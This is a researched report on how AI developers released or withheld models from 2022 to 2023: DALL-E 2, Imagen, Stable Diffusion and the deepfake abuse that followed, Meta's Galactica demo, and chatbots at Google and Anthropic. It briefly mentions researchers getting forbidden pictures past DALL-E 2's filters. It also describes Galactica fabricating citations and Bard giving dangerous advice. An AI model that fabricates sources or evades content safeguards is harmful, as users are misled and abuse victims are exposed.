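OpenAI also asked these users not to share realistic images containing faces. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*, the company feared that fraudsters would fake pictures of celebrities and politicians. It later allowed realistic faces of people who do not exist, after adding measures to block images of public figures.

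On 20 July OpenAI began inviting a million people from the waiting list. Admitting that many would have taken 19 years at the rate it had set in May. OpenAI charged $15 for 115 requests beyond a free allowance and gave users the right to sell their pictures (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). The system still rejected uploaded photographs with realistic faces and requests for public figures. OpenAI also prohibited violent, adult and political images, and had removed the most explicit material from the training data.

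### Google declines to release Imagen

Google had a rival system, Imagen, by then. Google's paper on it is dated 23 May 2022 in Papernotes' *Imagen*, less than seven weeks after DALL-E 2 was announced. On a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones, where lower is better, Imagen scored 7.27 and DALL-E 2 10.39. People who compared the two systems' pictures side by side also preferred Imagen's.

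Google Research said it would release neither the code for its Imagen model nor a public demonstration. It cited the risk of misuse but wrote more about the model's faults. Google had trained Imagen partly on LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions from the web that was known to contain pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In Google's early tests, Imagen tended to produce people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. It was also worse at drawing people than other subjects.

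Google was admitting to defects in Imagen as well as warning of a danger, so the charge that it withheld the model to create hype is less persuasive than it was for GPT-2. Withholding the model still hindered research by preventing outside auditing, which Google itself acknowledged was valuable. Google also published Imagen's design, so other developers could learn from the model but could not examine its faults.

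### Stable Diffusion, August 2022

One of those developers was Stability AI, a start-up that worked with academics in Munich and the company Runway. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credited insights from DALL-E 2 and Imagen. The company's model, Stable Diffusion, could make a picture in seconds on a good home graphics card. Stability AI reported that more than 10,000 testers were already making 1.7 million images a day on its servers. In late September, DALL-E 2's 1.5 million users made about 2 million a day.

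Stability AI also planned to release its model in steps, starting with a hosted trial, then giving the weights to researchers and later to everyone. Tokenized gives 10 August as the date of the release to researchers. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) put the number of researchers at just over a thousand, and reported that the plan for a public release was already controversial because the model lacked DALL-E 2's filters against public figures and offensive content.

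Someone leaked the weights before the company was ready to release them, a risk that is hard to control once a thousand people have copies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August, records that the model appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan and that users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. Solaiman places the leak 12 days after the hosted trial began, and notes that serious research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

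Stability AI published the weights officially on 22 August. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, summed up the difference from DALL-E: "they released the whole thing". Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described two safeguards. A licence made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally, and a filter removed unwanted images by default. But anyone running the model on their own computer could switch the filter off, and the company could do little to enforce the licence.

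### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 about four and a half months (138 days) before the public could download Stable Diffusion, and Google announced Imagen three months (91 days) before. Both leads were shorter than the six months between the announcement of GPT-2 and the first public full-size copy. OpenAI's lead was shorter still if Midjourney is counted, a hosted image generator that opened to the public in July, as KION reported.

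OpenAI had been selling DALL-E 2 for 33 days when a free alternative appeared. People could use it without a waiting list, a charge per picture or an account that OpenAI could close, and programmers could modify it. Stability AI, which released the model, raised $101 million in October. Google had withheld a system that beat DALL-E 2 in Google's own tests, and had no product based on it or on its chatbots.

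On 28 September OpenAI dropped the waiting list, and in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) it credited better filters and what it had learned from real use. Some readers suspected that it was responding to competition. The top comment under Slashdot's *OpenAI Will Remove Its Waitlist for DALL-E, Giving Anyone Immediate Access* (2022) was headed "Too late!" and praised Stable Diffusion for being free and for not banning people over forbidden topics. The timing fits, since OpenAI acted 37 days after Stable Diffusion's release. However, OpenAI had announced the jump to a million users in July, before that release, so it was already opening up quickly.

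OpenAI relaxed its rules on who could use DALL-E 2 much more than its rules on what they could make. It opened an API seven months after the launch, but OpenAI's *DALL E 3 System Card* shows that the next version still had blocklists and programs to detect and refuse forbidden requests. OpenAI could enforce these content restrictions only because it had kept the model's weights private.

### What people did with the open model

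The worst documented harm has been sexual images of real people made without their consent. Two days after Stable Diffusion's public release, Reddit banned three forums for sexual images made with it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that such images mostly showed celebrities at first. In September 2022 a technique called DreamBooth let people teach a model a particular person's face from three to five photographs. Others then packaged these methods into simple applications that could make sexual images of a private person from their social media pictures.

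In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants built to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. In a sample of 2,000 that they examined closely, 96% depicted women. Most were small add-on files for Stable Diffusion or Flux, another open-weight model. Someone with a powerful home computer could make one from 20 pictures in about 15 minutes. The count includes variants with no stated sexual purpose, although many had labels that suggested one.

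By 2026 most of the targets were no longer celebrities, at least on one 4chan board where people request such material. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 sexual images and videos from 41 days of posts and classed 55.8% as showing non-celebrities. They attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family. These figures depend on automatic classifiers, and because the board attracts abusers, they describe how abusers work more than how common abuse is.

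Website owners have found the models hard to remove. The Oxford Internet Institute reported that Civitai, the main site for sharing the variants, promised to delete all those depicting real people. Users then saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, another site, according to Kamachee and colleagues. Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the sexual models they traced to one archive had been deleted from their original site at least once but were still available. Stability AI could not have recalled the models either. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that developers of open-weight models can at least record who downloads them.

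### Whether the restraint achieved anything

OpenAI and Google failed to stop the technology spreading. They may have sped up its spread, since their published results gave other developers ideas and a target. OpenAI warned in its document on DALL-E 2's risks, quoted in the press report mentioned earlier, that the preview could lead others to invest more in similar technology.

Some people's conclusion that the restraint was pointless needs separate evidence. DALL-E 2 was public and popular, yet Kamachee and colleagues know of no case in which people used it at scale to make intimate images of particular individuals, although researchers did get some forbidden pictures past its filters. The absence of known cases is partly due to Stable Diffusion, which left abusers little reason to struggle with DALL-E 2's filters after August 2022. Still, OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 from becoming a common tool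 for this abuse while offering it to more than a million people.

Stability AI's later releases provide a rough test of the value of precautions. The company filtered adult material out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Users complained, and the company appears to have trained its 2023 model, SDXL, on such material again. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for three sexual terms and found 128 results for the filtered generation, compared with at least 179,345 for the first generation and 300,000 for SDXL.

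The raw counts exaggerate the effect of filtering because the filtered version was unpopular for every purpose. The ratio of sexual to non-sexual variants is a fairer measure. It was 0.49 for the first generation, 0.20 for the filtered one and 0.69 for SDXL. The ratio fell by about 60% between the first generation and the filtered one, though other changes may have contributed. Since all three generations had open weights, developers evidently have useful options between full release and no release.

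Kamachee and colleagues argue that precautions are still useful after a rival has released a similar model, because difficulty deters people even when it does not stop the most determined. They call the opposing view the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They compare the situation to film and music piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. Many people who make abusive images are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up if the easiest tools block their requests.

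The 4chan study weakens this reply somewhat. On that board, people post a photograph and request an image they lack the skill to make, and a small group of skilled users fulfills the requests. The most productive of them made 780 items. Obstacles that stop most people therefore protect fewer victims than one might expect, although an abuser still has to find such a forum and be willing to ask.

Keeping a model on a company's servers protects people only if the company uses its control to prevent abuse. In late December 2025, users of Grok, a closed system from Elon Musk's company xAI, began using its image editor to undress people in photographs. The editor produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour, and Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million over 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Open-weight tools had been available for more than three years, but a convenient service with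 weak safeguards still added abuse on an enormous scale. The spread of Stable Diffusion had therefore not made other companies' precautions irrelevant.

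## Galactica, November 2022: a science-writing demo taken down in three days

On Tuesday 15 November 2022, less than three months after Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, just as openly. It published the model's weights and opened a website where anyone could try it, then closed the website that Thursday. Meta had not announced any danger before the launch and reported no safety finding afterwards. The warnings came from scientists and journalists who had tried the demo.

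The model came from Papers with Code, a Meta team that ran a machine-learning research website of the same name. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Galactica* as a remedy for information overload, since researchers were posting an average of 516 papers a day to a single online archive by May 2022. They trained five versions, the largest with 120 billion parameters, on 48 million scientific papers along with reference works, computer code, and databases of molecules and proteins. Ordinary web pages made up about 1% of the training text. The developers hoped that a smaller, carefully chosen collection would serve science better than the whole web, and some of their results supported this. On a test of 434 well-known equations, Galactica wrote 68.2% correctly and the latest GPT-3 wrote 49.0%.

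Meta went further in its launch announcement, promising that Galactica could "summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles" and more. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that anyone who typed in some text would get "a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". According to Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense*, the website did warn users to verify what they read, because the text might look authentic and confident and still be wrong.

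### What the demo produced

Tristan Greene, a journalist at The Next Web, asked Galactica for a research paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Greene (2022), in *Meta takes new AI system offline*, recalled that the text recommended glass for weight loss because he needed his daily allotment of "dietary silicon". Researchers do study silicon in food, which made the nonsense sound better informed. He also obtained articles praising suicide and antisemitism.

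Other users made ordinary requests and still got false answers. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of language models, found that 85% of a Galactica article about him was incorrect, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). In *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, Snoswell and Burgess (2022) wrote that when they asked it to explain concepts from their own fields, it used the right vocabulary but mixed up the details of related algorithms. They concluded that an explanation is useless to readers who must already be experts to check it.

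Meta had apparently put a filter on the demo, but it worked badly. Vice reported that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS", all legitimate subjects of research, returned nothing. The demo still produced essays in favour of antisemitism.

### Why the model invented references

Galactica, like GPT-2, generates text by repeatedly adding a likely next piece. It has no catalogue of papers to consult. During training, the developers marked every citation in the 48 million papers and put the cited paper's title and first author between the marks. Where a scientist would cite something, the model therefore generates a title and a surname piece by piece, as it does the rest of the text.

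If thousands of papers cite the same work at such a point, the most likely words are its real title. If the subject is obscure, or no suitable paper exists, the most likely words still form a title in the style of the field, followed by the name of someone who works in it. No step checks whether the paper exists. Andrew Ng, a well-known teacher of machine learning, pointed out in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* that training rewards a model for producing likely text, and that a model can do this well while making up facts.

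The developers had measured part of the problem by checking whether each model could name the cited work for 1,869 citations from papers kept out of the training data. The largest version succeeded 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best search method they tried. That was a real advance, but nearly two in three of the model's suggestions were wrong. Some of these may have been real and relevant papers, but the score does not separate them from invented ones. The difference matters to users because a search engine returns papers that exist, even when it misses the right one.

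The team had also tried replacing titles with code numbers in citations. The model cited more accurately with titles, but its smaller versions invented more citations that way than with code numbers. The team acknowledged in its paper that language models needed some way to verify their output before anyone built products on them, and left that for future work.

### The objections and LeCun's defence

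Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, asked Galactica about subjects he knew and wrote on 17 November that every answer was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". He worried mainly that its text would get into real submissions, where reviewers would struggle to detect it, and that other papers would copy its false citations, crediting researchers with work they had never written. He called this an era of "deep scientific fakes". He did not think a warning about errors was enough, and text copied from a website does not include the site's warning.

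Marcus went further and predicted a tipping point in the spread of misinformation. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected in principle, arguing that language models have access only to the distribution of words in their training data, not to truth. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wanted filters and tests for misuse before release. He told CNET's *Meta Trained an AI on 48M Science Papers* (2022) that Meta's AI division, unlike DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, had no safety team. Snoswell and Burgess added that earlier that year Meta had dissolved its Responsible Innovation team, whose job was to look for potential harms to society from the company's products.

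LeCun compared Galactica to a driving assistant, which helps the driver but leaves them in charge. After the demo closed, he tweeted: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" The Columbia statistician Andrew Gelman criticised this reaction in a blog post, *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism*, and LeCun replied in the comments. He called Galactica a "super predictive keyboard" and a research project that Meta had put online so people could find its weaknesses. He complained that critics had fed it absurd requests and then predicted the end of society. He likened this to banning kitchen knives because people can stab each other with them.

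Gelman answered that requesting an essay on eating glass is a way of finding a weakness, so LeCun could hardly invite people to find weaknesses and then call such requests abuse. The comparison with a keyboard was also hard to reconcile with LeCun's launch-day promise that Galactica would produce a whole paper. The kitchen-knife argument covers only people who set out to get something horrible, whereas Black, Snoswell and Burgess had used the demo roughly as Meta suggested.

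LeCun also told Greene to read the section on toxicity in Meta's paper, where Galactica did better than comparable models. In one of those tests, the developers gave each model 5,000 openings and had a program score the next 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for offensive language. A model could do well on this test and still write a calm, well-formatted article on the benefits of antisemitism when a user asks for one.

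### What kind of withdrawal it was

In a statement, Meta thanked people for their feedback and said it had "paused the demo for now". When MIT Technology Review asked why, Meta referred the magazine to that statement, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database.

LeCun told Gelman that the Papers with Code team was so distraught at the reaction that it took the demo down without any instruction from managers or the publicity department. In early 2023, The Decoder reported him as saying that the team had done so to protect its mental health. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that Meta wanted to make sure "that people were not misled into using it". Both reasons may be true, but only Pineau's, which she gave a year later, is about safety.

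Meta closed the public demo but left the weights public throughout. *SciDFM* (2024), which describes a newer scientific model, still used two versions of Galactica for comparison nearly two years later. OpenAI had done the opposite with GPT-2, letting journalists try the full model while keeping the weights from researchers. Closing the Galactica demo shut out curious visitors, but anyone with the hardware could still use the model to mass-produce false papers. The largest version ran on a single server, and the smaller ones needed less. If Black was right about the danger, closing the website made misuse less convenient but did not prevent it.

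### Why critics saw incompetence

In 2019 few people could examine the danger that OpenAI warned of, so critics speculated about its motives. Meta claimed that Galactica was useful, and anyone with a browser could test that claim in minutes. The faults were easy to see, and people asked how Meta had missed them. MIT Technology Review, in a passage quoted by the blogger Hasnain, wrote that the launch "smacks of the same naivete" that Microsoft showed with Tay.

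Critics accused Meta of hype, meaning that it had exaggerated what the model could do for scientists. Nobody could accuse it of exaggerating the danger, as critics had accused OpenAI of doing. Gelman briefly considered whether Meta had removed the demo to draw attention to it, but thought that would be "too clever by half".

Ross Taylor, the paper's lead author, later conceded much of the criticism. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced, he said that eight people had done the work, about a tenth of the usual number for such a project. He said they were overstretched, had "lost situational awareness" and had released a base model "without checks". A *base model* has learned to continue text but has had no later training in how to respond to people. The team had wanted to learn what scientists would ask, and had assumed that with four disclaimers people would take the faults in good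 faith. Taylor admitted that they should have known better.

Ng supported the researchers and praised their quick response, but he would have preferred trials with limited access first, the approach OpenAI had taken with DALL-E 2.

### ChatGPT, two weeks later

On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot that also invented facts and stated them fluently. OpenAI acknowledged this in its announcement and called the problem "challenging" to fix. By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months. LeCun maintained that Galactica produced less false information than ChatGPT. Meta published its Galactica paper before ChatGPT's release, so the tests in it can't confirm or refute his claim.

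LeCun blamed the difference in reception on prejudice against Meta. Ng partly agreed. He thought a lesser-known or more trusted company would have had more leeway, citing Stability AI, which he believed had faced little criticism over Stable Diffusion. He considered it reasonable to judge companies by their record. In a January 2023 tweet quoted by Fast Company Middle East, LeCun wrote that established companies have less to gain and more to lose from flawed demos than start-ups do.

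Distrust of Meta does not seem to have been enough to close a demo. In August 2022 the company released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot for general conversation, which soon made what Vice called "offensive and untrue" statements. Meta faced similar criticism but left the chatbot online. Unlike Galactica, BlenderBot had not been presented as a source of scientific knowledge.

That claim to authority probably did more damage than Meta's name. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington who studies how information spreads, told CNET that the problem was promoting Galactica as a source of facts when it behaved like a game of autocomplete. In *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, a study in *AI and Society*, Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025) also stress the gap between Meta's promotion and what they call the model's "abysmal outputs", and attribute that gap to how the model works. They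 argue more broadly that language models cannot produce strong hypotheses to explain what scientists observe. Galactica's failure is weak evidence for such a general claim, and the abilities of later models count against it.

The gap was more visible because Meta had invited scientists, who tested the model on subjects they knew and regarded even one false reference as a serious fault. Many of ChatGPT's users wanted a poem or a draft email, where factual errors matter less or do not arise.

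The interface may also have mattered, though the evidence for this is weaker. Galactica's website offered finished documents, such as literature reviews, lecture notes and encyclopedia articles, in a form that readers associate with checked work. A chatbot answers in a conversation, where the user can question it.

The clearest difference between the two systems was further training. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human judgements of good and bad answers, which also taught it to decline many harmful requests. Meta's team had instead mixed examples of questions and tasks into Galactica's original training, and its paper listed the lack of a comparison between the two methods as a limitation. A base model given the title of an essay in favour of eating glass continues the essay. Further training can therefore explain why ChatGPT produced fewer scandals of that sort, but it cannot explain why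 the public forgave ChatGPT for inventing references, as Galactica had also done. Galactica's claim to scientific authority better explains the difference in public reaction.

### Meta's second thoughts

Pineau told VentureBeat that Galactica had been a research project with a "low-key release", and that the gap between what people expected and what the research could do was too big. The launch announcement and LeCun's tweet had helped create those expectations. She regretted publishing the model without a guide to responsible use and said today Meta "would just manage the release". She also said people still asked her for the model.

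By August 2024 LeCun thought events had proved him right. Naik (2024), in *Who Killed Galactica*, quotes him as saying that language models had not hurt scientific publishing, "let alone destroyed" it, and had probably helped. This is a fair reply to Marcus's claim about a tipping point. Black's main prediction was more modest. He expected false citations to slip into real papers and spread, which could happen without destroying scientific publishing.

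Developers have since reduced this fault, at least on topics with a broad scientific consensus. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in a Harvard journal on misinformation, cites a 2025 finding by Volk and colleagues that only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were invented when they asked about such topics. The article treats this as episodic evidence and notes that error rates vary greatly by topic. Galactica's critics were right about the model they tested, but those who thought such errors would always make language models useless for science were too pessimistic.

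Meta was more careful with its next language model, Llama, in February 2023. Researchers had to fill in a form to get the weights, and when someone asked why, LeCun replied that people had thrown "vitriol at our face" the last time Meta made a model available to everyone. A week later somebody posted a link to Llama's weights on 4chan.

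## Chatbots held back at Google and Anthropic, 2020 to 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, at least two other companies had chatbots they had chosen not to release. Google had been developing one for years and had shown it on stage. Anthropic, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff in early 2021, had trained one in the spring of 2022 but kept it from the public. Both companies gave safety as a reason, and both opened a chatbot to the public in March 2023, after ChatGPT had become a sensation.

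### Meena and LaMDA

Google's chatbot began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. Google introduced it in January 2020 as Meena. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) reports that Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, 1.7 times the size of GPT-2, and was trained on public social media conversations.

Google paid people to hold about 100 conversations with each of several chatbots. For every reply, they recorded whether it made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "I don't know" makes sense after almost any question but is not specific. The average of the two percentages was 79% for Meena, 86% for people, and 56% for the best rivals, Mitsuku and Cleverbot. DialoGPT, which Microsoft had published without its last piece of code, scored 48%. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) cautions that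 Google's team had written the missing code itself. Meena also made jokes, telling one person that a cow had studied "bovine sciences" at Harvard and that horses go to "Hayvard".

The judges were supposed to reject replies that seemed factually wrong, but they relied on common sense, so they could accept a plausible invention. Adiwardana and Luong left factual accuracy for later work. They said Google was not releasing a public demonstration because of unsolved problems with safety and bias, though it might share the model with researchers in the coming months.

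Meena's developers wanted at least a limited release, like OpenAI's release of GPT-2. A *Wall Street Journal* account, republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, reports that Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Google had adopted those principles in 2018, after employees protested its work for the American military. Some staff also remembered what had happened to Microsoft with Tay.

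Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer design behind GPT-2 and ChatGPT, then joined De Freitas. The team renamed the chatbot LaMDA and made it more than 50 times larger. At the company's annual conference in May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two recorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane.

Google's technical paper, *LaMDA* (2022), gives some support to the company's caution. It found that making the model larger improved its conversation more than its safety and factual accuracy. To improve those, the team trained a classifier on human-labelled examples to filter out unsafe replies, and let the model consult a search system, a translator and a calculator. Google had therefore described the weakness behind Galactica's invented references, and a partial remedy, ten months before Meta put Galactica online.

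### The two researchers leave

De Freitas and Shazeer told colleagues that chatbots would revolutionise internet search. They asked Google to give outside researchers access to LaMDA, then to build it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, and later to offer a public demonstration. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not let the public try it.

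Pichai personally asked the two men to stay but did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, whose chatbots play characters such as Socrates. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google, says the company considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 but dropped the idea after he caused controversy inside it by concluding that LaMDA was sentient. Google, which later fired him for publishing his conversations with the chatbot, said his concerns had no merit. If his account is right, a mistaken concern about sentience helped to delay a product that had other faults.

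### ChatGPT and the "code red"

At a staff meeting in early December 2022, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it already had LaMDA. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that Google had similar technology but more to lose. According to CNBC's report of the meeting, reposted by Newsio (2022), Dean said Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was moving "more conservatively". Billions of people relied on Google's search engine for correct answers, whereas ChatGPT had just passed a million users. Dean added that such models made things up and might say, for example, that elephants lay the largest eggs.

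Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's managers declared a "code red". Grant and Metz reported in the *New York Times* that Pichai had upended the work of many groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google moved people from research and from its trust and safety department to help build and release AI products before a conference expected in May.

Google also relaxed its standards. It scores each product's readiness in categories such as child safety and fairness, the company's term for reducing bias. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, describes a December meeting led by Jen Gennai, who was in charge of AI governance. She told her team that child safety would still need a score of 100%, but that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness. Employees said Google's leaders expected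 the public to forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment.

At the start of February, Google still looked cautious. Fortune (2023) contrasted it with OpenAI, which had released its own experiment, and cited an internal memo in which one team was asked to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". On 6 February, Google announced a test version of its chatbot, Bard, which used technology from LaMDA. Pichai had promised a release "very soon" the week before, as Bove (2023) noted in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*.

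### Bard's wrong answer

Google advertised Bard on Twitter with a short animation in which someone asks what discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could describe to a nine-year-old. Bard's answer included the claim that the telescope had taken the very first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. In fact, the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken the first such pictures in 2004.

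Reuters pointed out the mistake on Wednesday 8 February, shortly before Google presented its AI plans at an event in Paris. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value that day, and its shares fell by as much as 9% during trading, according to *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (Coulter and Bensinger, 2023). A Google spokesperson said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, which the company was starting with outside testers that week, after it had published the advertisement.

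Investors had reasons to sell besides the mistake about a telescope, which is often blamed for the $100 billion loss. At the Paris presentation, Google did not explain when or how it would put the chatbot into its search engine. The day before, Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine that already used ChatGPT's technology. The *Journal* reported that Microsoft's preview also contained factual errors, yet Microsoft's shares rose about 3% on the Wednesday.

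This suggests that investors were worried less about the error than about Google falling behind, in which case the earlier delay caused part of the loss. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said Google had seemingly fallen "asleep" on putting AI into search and then rushed the announcement to catch up, which led to the wrong answer. Dean had warned about this kind of mistake in December.

### Warnings from staff

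Google asked its employees to test Bard before opening it to the public in March. Bloomberg, which spoke to 18 current and former workers and saw internal documents, reported that one tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another said it regularly gave instructions for landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its scuba diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee had written in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts wrong.

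In March, members of Gennai's team wrote in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled them. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added risks to the reviewers' list and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Some other employees thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. But even by Gennai's account, the reviewers could only advise, and the leaders who made the decision were under pressure to catch up with OpenAI.

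Google also tried to lower expectations. Mollman (2023), in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*, reports that Bard's head described the product to staff as "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search". Meta, by contrast, had promoted Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge. Google's description was hard to reconcile with its own advertisement, in which Bard answered the sort of factual question people usually type into a search engine.

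### Was Google being careful or protecting itself?

Critics inside the industry suspected that Google's caution was really about money. Advertising supplied more than 80% of its revenue, and people click on advertisements while they look through search results. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who was building a rival technology, told Grant and Metz that nobody would click on any if Google gave "the perfect answer to each query". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, denied that Google had been cautious at all, saying in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* that "they weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue streams". Suleyman is hardly neutral, since he went on to run Microsoft's AI business. He claims in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* that Google nearly launched first.

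Fear for its reputation explains why Google kept Meena from the public and also refused to give a few outside researchers access. Advertising alone does not explain the second refusal, because that access would not have lost Google any clicks. The *Journal*'s sources said that years of disputes over bias and accuracy had made executives wary that a public demonstration might harm Google's name and its search business. Two of Google's leaders later gave similar accounts. NDTV reported Pichai as saying in October 2025 that the chatbot had not reached a level where people "would have been okay with Google putting out that product". He thought Google might have launched it a few months later anyway. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes Brin, Google's co-founder, as saying in December 2025 that the company had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things". Apart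 from this caution, he thought Google had invested too little.

Reputation and safety overlap here, because a chatbot that gives dangerous diving advice can harm both its users and its maker. In December 2022, the public's response to ChatGPT showed that people would put up with errors. This lowered the reputational risk of releasing a flawed chatbot and raised the risk of having none, but the danger of bad advice to an individual user stayed the same. If safety had been the deciding reason, Google would have needed better test results before changing its mind. Google says it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, but its reviewers still thought Bard wasn't ready in March 2023.

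Google's treatment of its safety staff also counts against the more flattering explanation. The two leaders of its ethical AI team left in 2020 and 2021 after a dispute over research. One said Google had fired her, which Google denied. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. Most of the delay therefore looks like ordinary caution by a company with a valuable name and a profitable business to protect. The delay still spared the public some bad advice, but it lasted only as long as it served Google's commercial interests.

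### Claude, ready in 2022

Anthropic had about 50 employees in the summer of 2022 and no famous product to protect. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for *TIME*, the company had just finished training a chatbot, Claude, that was far more powerful than anything its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had seen. He decided not to release it and continued testing it internally. ChatGPT appeared about three months later.

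Amodei told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said, "but it's not totally clear-cut." He gave the same reason on a podcast in February 2026, according to NDTV, and added that a race would not have left enough time to build the systems safely. He said Anthropic could release Claude once another company had released its chatbot and started the race.

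Anthropic's explanation at the time was slightly different. In *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, the company said it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. The passage does not mention a race between companies, but it comes just after a statement that Anthropic did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

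Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate. In his case cooperating meant waiting, but he said the AI market rewarded companies that took risks and punished those that waited. He wanted to change the incentives so that nobody faced that choice.

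The comparison leaves out that his opponent did not know he was cooperating. According to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, OpenAI heard rumours in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Four people familiar with the matter said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ordered staff to release a competing product as fast as possible. They released ChatGPT two weeks later. OpenAI had previously considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4.

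If this account is right, Claude started the race even though Anthropic had kept it from the public. Anthropic had made no public promise to hold its chatbot back, so Altman had no reason to think it would.

Amodei estimates that the world "gained a few months" from his decision to withhold Claude. That seems fair if the alternative was releasing it in late summer, about three months before ChatGPT. But if Anthropic had never built Claude, OpenAI might have kept to its plan for March, more than three months after ChatGPT's launch. On these rough dates, the delay from withholding Claude roughly cancelled the speed-up from building it. OpenAI might have hurried for some other reason, as several of its staff were already working on chat products.

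### Doubts about Anthropic's reason

A sceptic could argue that Anthropic delayed Claude because it was not ready to launch, rather than because of safety concerns, and that it missed its chance and later described the delay as a matter of principle. The company may have lacked the computing power to serve a chatbot to millions of people and, with about 50 employees, the staff to turn a research model into a product. Google's spokesman made a similar point about LaMDA, saying there is a big gap between a prototype and something people can safely use every day.

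Some of the evidence fits this reading. Anthropic made its statement in March 2023, after ChatGPT had succeeded, when it was more flattering to have held back on principle than to have been slow. Anthropic launched a few months after its rival, as a company that was simply behind would also have done.

However, OpenAI turned its existing technology into a product in two weeks, so being ready to launch may have required less than it sounds. Even with a shortage of computing power, Anthropic might still have been able to offer Claude to a limited number of people through a waiting list, as OpenAI had done with DALL-E 2. Amodei also admitted that he was not sure he had been right, which makes his account more believable. To settle the matter, outsiders would need to know how many chips Anthropic had in 2022 and how well Claude worked then. Anthropic may have had both motives, since waiting is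 easier for a company that would find a launch difficult.

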